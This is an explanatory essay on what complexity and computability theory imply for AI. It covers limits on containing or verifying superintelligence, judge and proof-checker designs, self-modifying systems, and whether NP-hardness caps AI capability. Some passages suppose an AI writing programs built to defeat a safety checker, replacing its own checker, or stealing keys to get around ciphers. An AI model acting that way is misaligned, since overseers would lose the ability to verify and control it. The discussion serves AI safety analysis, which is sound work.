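In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of outside cryptographers found that, at the sizes people use, the new attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. But making the lattices larger would add much less security against quantum computers than people had believed. The group expects improvements to the attack and does not know whether they will ever reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It still recommends moving to the new standards, because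 the older systems are easier for a quantum computer to break, and advises designing systems so that a broken scheme can be replaced quickly. NIST announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

Anthropic found no improved attack on lattices without the special structure, and some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for these lattices. In the dispute over AES, too, a pattern that makes the system efficient may help an attacker, and no one can prove that it does not.

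Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have also found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies did not name the systems, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". If so, the supposed limit never existed, and people had mistaken their failure to find an attack for evidence that none was possible. A week before the statement, Aaronson (2026) had written in *Every call* that it would be astonishing luck if every current system survived AI mathematicians intact.

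### Intractability as a law of physics

In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Aaronson proposed treating the difficulty of NP-complete problems as a principle of physics, like the second law of thermodynamics or the ban on faster-than-light signals. The principle would be that no physical process can solve these problems efficiently. If a proposed theory allowed such a process, physicists could then count that as evidence against the theory.

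Soap films are one of the candidates Aaronson considered. Finding the shortest network that connects a set of pegs is an NP-hard problem, and a soap film stretched between the pegs might solve it because the film tends to shrink. Aaronson tried this with pegs between two glass plates. The film sometimes settled into a network that was not the shortest, because any small change would have made it longer.

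The principle would also give a reason to expect quantum mechanics to be exactly linear, meaning that each part of a combination of states develops as it would on its own. In 1998 Daniel Abrams and Lloyd showed that many nonlinear versions of the theory would let a computer magnify tiny differences between states and solve NP-complete problems quickly. Bennett's proof also relies on linearity, because it ensures that the distance between the two runs grows only when the program uses the box.

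Travel into the past would also conflict with the principle. Suppose a computer receives a key from its own future. If the key is right, the computer sends it back unchanged, and otherwise it sends back the next key on the list. The only consistent history is one where the right key arrives, because the computer would send back a different key from any wrong one it received. The computer therefore finds the right key with a single test.

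One objection is that the principle combines a mathematical conjecture with a physical one. It requires that no fast quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems exists, and that nothing in nature outperforms a quantum computer. A practical algorithm showing that P = NP would make the principle false without any discovery in physics. The second law does not depend in this way on an open problem in mathematics.

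It is also hard to see how an experiment could test a claim about what happens as problems grow without limit, because every experiment involves problems of limited size. OpenAI's algorithm for satisfiability shows that the growth of a running time can be irrelevant at any size that fits into a computer. A physical principle that gave figures for time and energy at particular sizes would be easier to test, but nobody knows what the figures should be.

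Computer scientists have revised a similar principle before. Many once thought that an ordinary computer could efficiently simulate any physical process. In his 2014 talk *Remarks on the Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, Aaronson said that quantum computing had led many researchers to believe this is false, and that no counterexample is known to the version that allows quantum computers. He regards even the original Church-Turing thesis, in its physical form, as an empirical truth rather than a logical one. His newer principle would also be empirical, supported by the failure of soap films and other devices but open to revision if one of them worked.

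## Claims that mathematics rules out superintelligence or safe AI

Arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) also use undecidability and NP-hardness. Some writers argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes as an entity smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Others argue that no such machine will exist, because the problems it would face are too hard or because nobody can model human intelligence. These arguments use real theorems, but they also depend on assumptions about how people will build AI and what they will use it for.

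### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues consider a machine that runs a program R on data about the state of the world and then acts on the result. Containing the machine means blocking R whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.

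The proof uses the same construction as Rice's theorem. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation, so that T itself can't cause harm, and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T halts, so a checker that was always right about harm would solve the halting problem.

The proof covers programs in general, so to apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program a Turing machine can. They think it would need this ability to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They also expect formal verification to be useless, because it works only for restricted programs and inputs.

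| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| No algorithm decides halting for every program and input | Theorem |
| Someone can define "harm" precisely enough for a program to check | Simplifying assumption |
| The checker must be right about every program and must always finish | Choice of what counts as containment |
| A superintelligence can run any program and act on the result | Claim about how people will build it |
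| A machine restricted enough to verify would be of little use | Claim about technology |

### The reply from Cambridge

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), accepts the theorem but denies that it makes safe AI impossible. Engineers can establish facts about a particular program, especially one designed to be easy to analyse, just as mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. CSER adds that a person with pencil and paper could follow any program too, but people choose what to work on for reasons.

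Even a machine that does run arbitrary programs can be easy to check for safety. The proof assumes that T runs in isolation and can hurt nobody, whatever it computes. If we delete the harmful act at the end, the remaining machine can still run any program, and by that assumption it is harmless. Safety depends on what a machine's outputs can affect, so it is harder to establish for a useful machine, which has to affect something.

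The definition of containment also goes beyond safety, because it requires the checker to let every harmless program run. A more cautious gatekeeper could run only the programs it can prove safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and does something forbidden if it finds one. Nobody can certify this program as safe today, but a gatekeeper can refuse to run it. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle comes from programs written to defeat the checker, not from typical ones. An AI might have reasons to write such programs, but the cautious gatekeeper would refuse to run those too.

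Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, and that approximate checks may be possible, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. CSER grants that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are very hard to predict. The theorem rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but it does not determine how safe any particular AI can be.

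### Rice's theorem and alignment

Several recent papers apply similar reasoning to alignment, meaning that an AI system behaves as people intend. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) concludes that perfect alignment of sufficiently general AI is mathematically unattainable, and suggests letting diverse AI systems keep one another in check. But even if alignment is undecidable, a particular system need not be misaligned, just as the halting theorem does not make any program run forever.

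Fox (2024) concludes in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether we can decide if a machine has a trait such as being moral or contained. One reason for caution is that the theorem concerns the function a program computes, while the harm a machine does also depends on its surroundings. For example, the same program might control a crane or a picture of a crane.

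Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can check whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that engineers can build aligned systems from parts with proven properties. In their simplest design, a second program called the judge examines every output of a neural network. If the judge rejects an output, the system gives a harmless default answer. As long as the network and the judge always halt, the system never releases an output the judge rejects, even if nobody understands how the network works.

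This design guarantees only what the judge can recognize, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty. They also warn about AI agents, which run a model repeatedly and act on the results. A judge that approves each output separately may miss harm that the whole series causes, and the series may never end. They propose forcing the agent to stop after a limited number of steps. Every question about its behavior then becomes decidable, but checking all the possibilities could still take far too long.

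Rice's theorem may not apply to existing language models. Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that they take in a limited amount of text at once and calculate with limited precision, so they are not Turing machines in the strict sense. However, checking even simple properties of neural networks is NP-hard. For these systems, the claim that no fast method can always check such properties depends on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP.

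Agarwal argues that a method of verifying alignment can have any two of three properties, but not all three. A method is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it approves every aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. A method that approves every system, for example, is complete and tractable but not sound. For safety, completeness is the property to give up, since the drawback is that some aligned systems fail the check.

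Part of Agarwal's argument concerns testing. Suppose a system outputs 1 if its input, a number between 0 and 1, is above a threshold, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so tests that miss this gap cannot distinguish them. But anyone who reads the two programs can see the thresholds, so the example shows a limit on testing without ruling out proofs about a program's text.

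### Systems that rewrite themselves

The strongest recent case for impossibility concerns AI that changes its own program. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether such a system will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita agrees with Melo and colleagues that an algorithm can check one fixed, finite system, but a safe system may later replace itself with a different one.

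The construction from the proof about harm shows why. A safe system could add a routine to itself that runs some program T and then does harm if T halts. Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a more capable AI supervise the first does not help, because the supervisor would be just as hard to verify.

But we can again restrict the class of changes, by building a system that installs a new version only with a machine-checked proof that the version is safe and follows this same rule. If the first version is safe, so is every later one, provided that the specification is right and the system cannot alter the checker. If the system can replace the checker, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem becomes a problem, because a consistent theory of the usual kind cannot prove that its own proofs are trustworthy.

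Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar arrangement and objects that the system would have to forgo some safe actions because their proofs are too complex, and so would no longer be fully general. This is a drawback, but people might accept an AI that improves itself more slowly. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) similarly proves that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case, and takes this as a reason to supply a separate proof for each one.

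In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) relies on several of these theorems but notes that they are worst-case results, which do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Großmann also argues, without using computability theory, that even if every AI system is aligned, many of them together may do harm through competition or their effects on institutions.

Nobody can yet write a precise specification of "harmless", let alone prove that a large language model meets it. This is a serious gap in knowledge and technology, but the theorems do not show that it is permanent.

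### Whether hard problems keep AI near human level

Another argument is that AI will never get far ahead of people because NP-hard problems are so difficult. If solving a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a billion times faster can handle problems only about 30 units larger. An AI with enormous computing power might therefore achieve only slightly more than we do.

The writer Ramez Naam applies this idea to AI that designs better AI. If the effort needed to design an intelligence grows with the square of its level, an AI at level 2, twice the level of the team that built it, could design an AI only at level √2, or about 1.4. Each generation would be less capable than the last, so there would be no runaway growth.

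In the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself, which would produce a new AI at 100 per cent of its level with very little effort. Naam could still be right that improvements become harder to find, but how quickly this happens is a question about AI research that no theorem settles.

Gwern then examines the premises of the general argument, noting that proofs of NP-hardness concern methods that find an exact answer in every case, which people rarely need. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. It is NP-hard, yet computers have solved a case with 85,900 cities, where the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. For 1,904,711 places around the world, they have found a route within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest.

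Complexity theory ignores constant factors. Two programs whose running times both grow like 2ⁿ belong to the same class even if one is a million times faster. An AI could gain such a factor from better code or specialised chips, and it could use more computers.

A small advantage can have large consequences. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating with that of a leading chess program from 2016. The difference implies that the program would win about 94 per cent of games, ignoring draws, and 99.8 per cent of five-game matches, even though neither player can compute perfect play. In a passage Gwern quotes, Aaronson remarks that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem, as long as their imperfect methods were better than ours.

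### How AlphaFold predicts proteins

Naam mentions protein folding as an exponentially difficult problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. In 1985 the chemist Ken Dill proposed a simplified model with only two kinds of amino acid, H (which avoids water) and P (which does not). The chain lies on a grid, with each amino acid on its own grid point and consecutive ones on neighbouring points. The best fold has the most contacts, meaning pairs of H's that are neighbours on the grid but not consecutive in the chain.

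On a square grid, the chain HPPH has no contacts when it is straight. If it bends around the four corners of a square, the two H's at its ends become neighbours, which gives one contact. A chain of 100 amino acids on a three-dimensional grid has more than 10⁶⁰ possible folds. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional grid. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the best fold for every chain of H's and P's.

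AlphaFold 2, which Google's DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's shape without searching for the best fold in this model or simulating how a real protein folds. It is a neural network trained on about 170,000 protein structures determined by experiment. For a new protein, it also uses the sequences of related proteins in other species. Positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are probably close together in the folded shape. The network then predicts the position of each atom and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. In a blind test in 2020, its median error for the backbone of the chain was about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom.

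This success does not contradict the proofs of NP-hardness, which concern all amino acid chains in a simplified model. To be useful to biologists, AlphaFold only has to make good predictions for the proteins in living things, most of which evolved to fold reliably, often in less than a second. An arbitrary chain usually has no single stable shape. AlphaFold can also make mistakes, and it tends to do worse when it finds few related sequences.

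### Problems that are hard in typical cases

Complexity theorists can answer that worst cases are not always rare. One example is the permanent of a table of numbers, which Valiant conjectured to be hard to compute. In 1991 the computer scientist Richard Lipton showed that a program that computes the permanent correctly for nearly all tables can be used to compute it for the rest. His method works with remainders after division by a large prime.

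1. To find the permanent of an *n* × *n* table A, choose a random table R.
2. Run the program on the tables A + R, A + 2R and so on up to A + (*n* + 1)R. Each of these, taken on its own, is a completely random table, so the program is very probably right about all of them if its errors are rare enough.
3. The permanent of A + *t*R is a polynomial in *t* of degree at most *n*, so the *n* + 1 answers determine it. Setting *t* = 0 gives the permanent of A.

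If no fast program works for every table, then no fast program can be right about nearly all tables. Later proofs extended this result to programs that are right about only a small share of tables. Some lattice problems have a similar property, which is one reason cryptographers use them.

Computing which side would win a game of Go under perfect play, from a random position on a very large board, also seems to be beyond any practical computer. An AI can beat every human player without doing this. The difficulty limits what the AI can achieve, but it doesn't protect people, who are even further from perfect play. Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither people nor AI are omnipotent.

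### Whether anyone can model human intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general abilities of a human being, is impossible. They say that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody will ever have an adequate model of human intelligence because it comes from a complex system. Such a system exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts interact in changing ways, and it has no fixed set of possible states. They don't claim that thinking involves anything beyond physics.

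They make this more precise with the idea of an ergodic process, in which following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. A gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters is not ergodic. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6. The average over many players grows by 5 per cent per round, but a typical player loses about 5 per cent per round. If a player starts with 100 dollars, the expected amount after 100 rounds is about 13,000 dollars, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents.

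Machine learning relies on training data that resemble the situations in which a system will later be used. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is not ergodic and keeps producing new situations, so good results on past data do not guarantee good results in the future.

Opponents often reply that the brain is a physical system, that a computer can simulate any physical system, and that a computer could therefore do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith correctly object that the second step, known as the bold physical Church-Turing thesis, is an unproved conjecture. They add that even if it is true, simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can obtain. The thesis therefore does not guarantee that anyone will build a machine with human-level intelligence.

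This doesn't establish that nobody will find an adequate model. Whether anyone can depends on what people can measure and discover, so the question belongs with physics and technology, even though Landgrebe and Smith call their conclusion mathematical. Mathematics can handle some non-ergodic behavior, since analyzing the gamble takes only a line of algebra. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems are far less regular than the gamble, which is true, but how much regularity a machine needs is an empirical question. A machine could also succeed without a guarantee, just as a doctor can cope with a new disease though nobody could have guaranteed it.

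The brain is a better counterexample than a simulation of it. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people respond well to new situations and that people are wholly physical. So the laws of physics permit a device weighing less than two kilograms that does what they say no machine can do. Evolution produced it without a mathematical model of the brain or its surroundings. Engineers can also train a neural network without writing down how it will solve a problem, as AlphaFold shows. Landgrebe and Smith extend their claim to trained models because, they argue, past data cannot cover the future. But past environments also shaped brains, through evolution and experience.

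The argument from the brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible. But if the bold thesis is false, a digital computer might be unable to reproduce it, and engineers might have to build another kind of machine. The argument also does not show that building general intelligence is easy. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that the algorithms for general reasoning cannot be too complicated, since evolution found them, but a commenter replies that this shows only that finding them is possible.

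Landgrebe and Smith also question the evidence from tests of AI. They cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems from a well-known programming test and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some models could also reproduce solutions they had apparently seen in training. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad tests do not prove an ability is absent, but they predict that machines will fail on anything missing from their training data. Three days before the date of their paper, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so no training data could have contained a proof, and the result is hard to explain as memorisation. It does not settle how well AI can handle everyday life, which lacks the fixed rules of mathematics.

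### What physics permits and what an AI could achieve

The opposite error is to assume that a sufficiently advanced AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. Fox says that no machine, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. The second limit depends on the physical Church-Turing thesis. Other things may also be unachievable, because an outcome can be physically possible even if nobody has a way to bring it about.

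The laws of physics allow a printer to print somebody's 256-bit key in seconds, but to do this on purpose, an attacker has to know which of 10⁷⁷ keys is the right one. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Lloyd's limit, could find the key in days, but an AI would first have to build that computer.

Sometimes the necessary data are missing. Sophocles wrote more than 120 plays, and only seven survive complete. Light that once reflected off the lost manuscripts may have carried their text into space, but nothing can catch up with it. Unless copies or other traces remain, a superintelligence could write a convincing play in his style but could not tell whether it matched a lost one.

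Even a very intelligent system can extract from data only the information they contain. Suppose that one drug cures 50 per cent of patients and another cures 51 per cent, and that the records show only who recovered. By the usual statistical standards, telling the two drugs apart takes about 39,000 patients in each group. A cleverer analyst could ask for more informative measurements, but could not get much more out of the same records.

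Experiments also take time. A trial that measures five-year survival lasts at least five years. Researchers can sometimes use an earlier sign, such as tumour size, but they first need evidence that it predicts survival. *10 quick takes about AGI* accepts that building molecular-scale machines might require trial and error even for a superintelligence, but expects the experiments to be quick or cheap. AI has already reduced the number of experiments researchers need in some fields. How far it can do so elsewhere depends on the subject, and no general theorem gives a figure.

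Some searches may remain too hard for any machine. The same author expects that some ciphers will resist even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would stop it from achieving its goals. An attacker who cannot break a cipher can steal the key or read the message before it is encrypted, and Gwern describes how intelligence agencies do this. Similarly, an AI that can't forecast an unstable process might be able to control it. Each alternative needs its own access or resources, so we have to check separately whether it would work.

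Theorems about computation apply to people as well as machines, unless people can compute something that Turing machines cannot. Replacing an automatic safety checker with a committee of experts does not avoid the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, because no committee that follows a fixed method can judge every program correctly. A superintelligence that wanted to design its own successor would also lack a general method for deciding whether an arbitrary new program would preserve its goals, so it would have to choose a design it could analyse.
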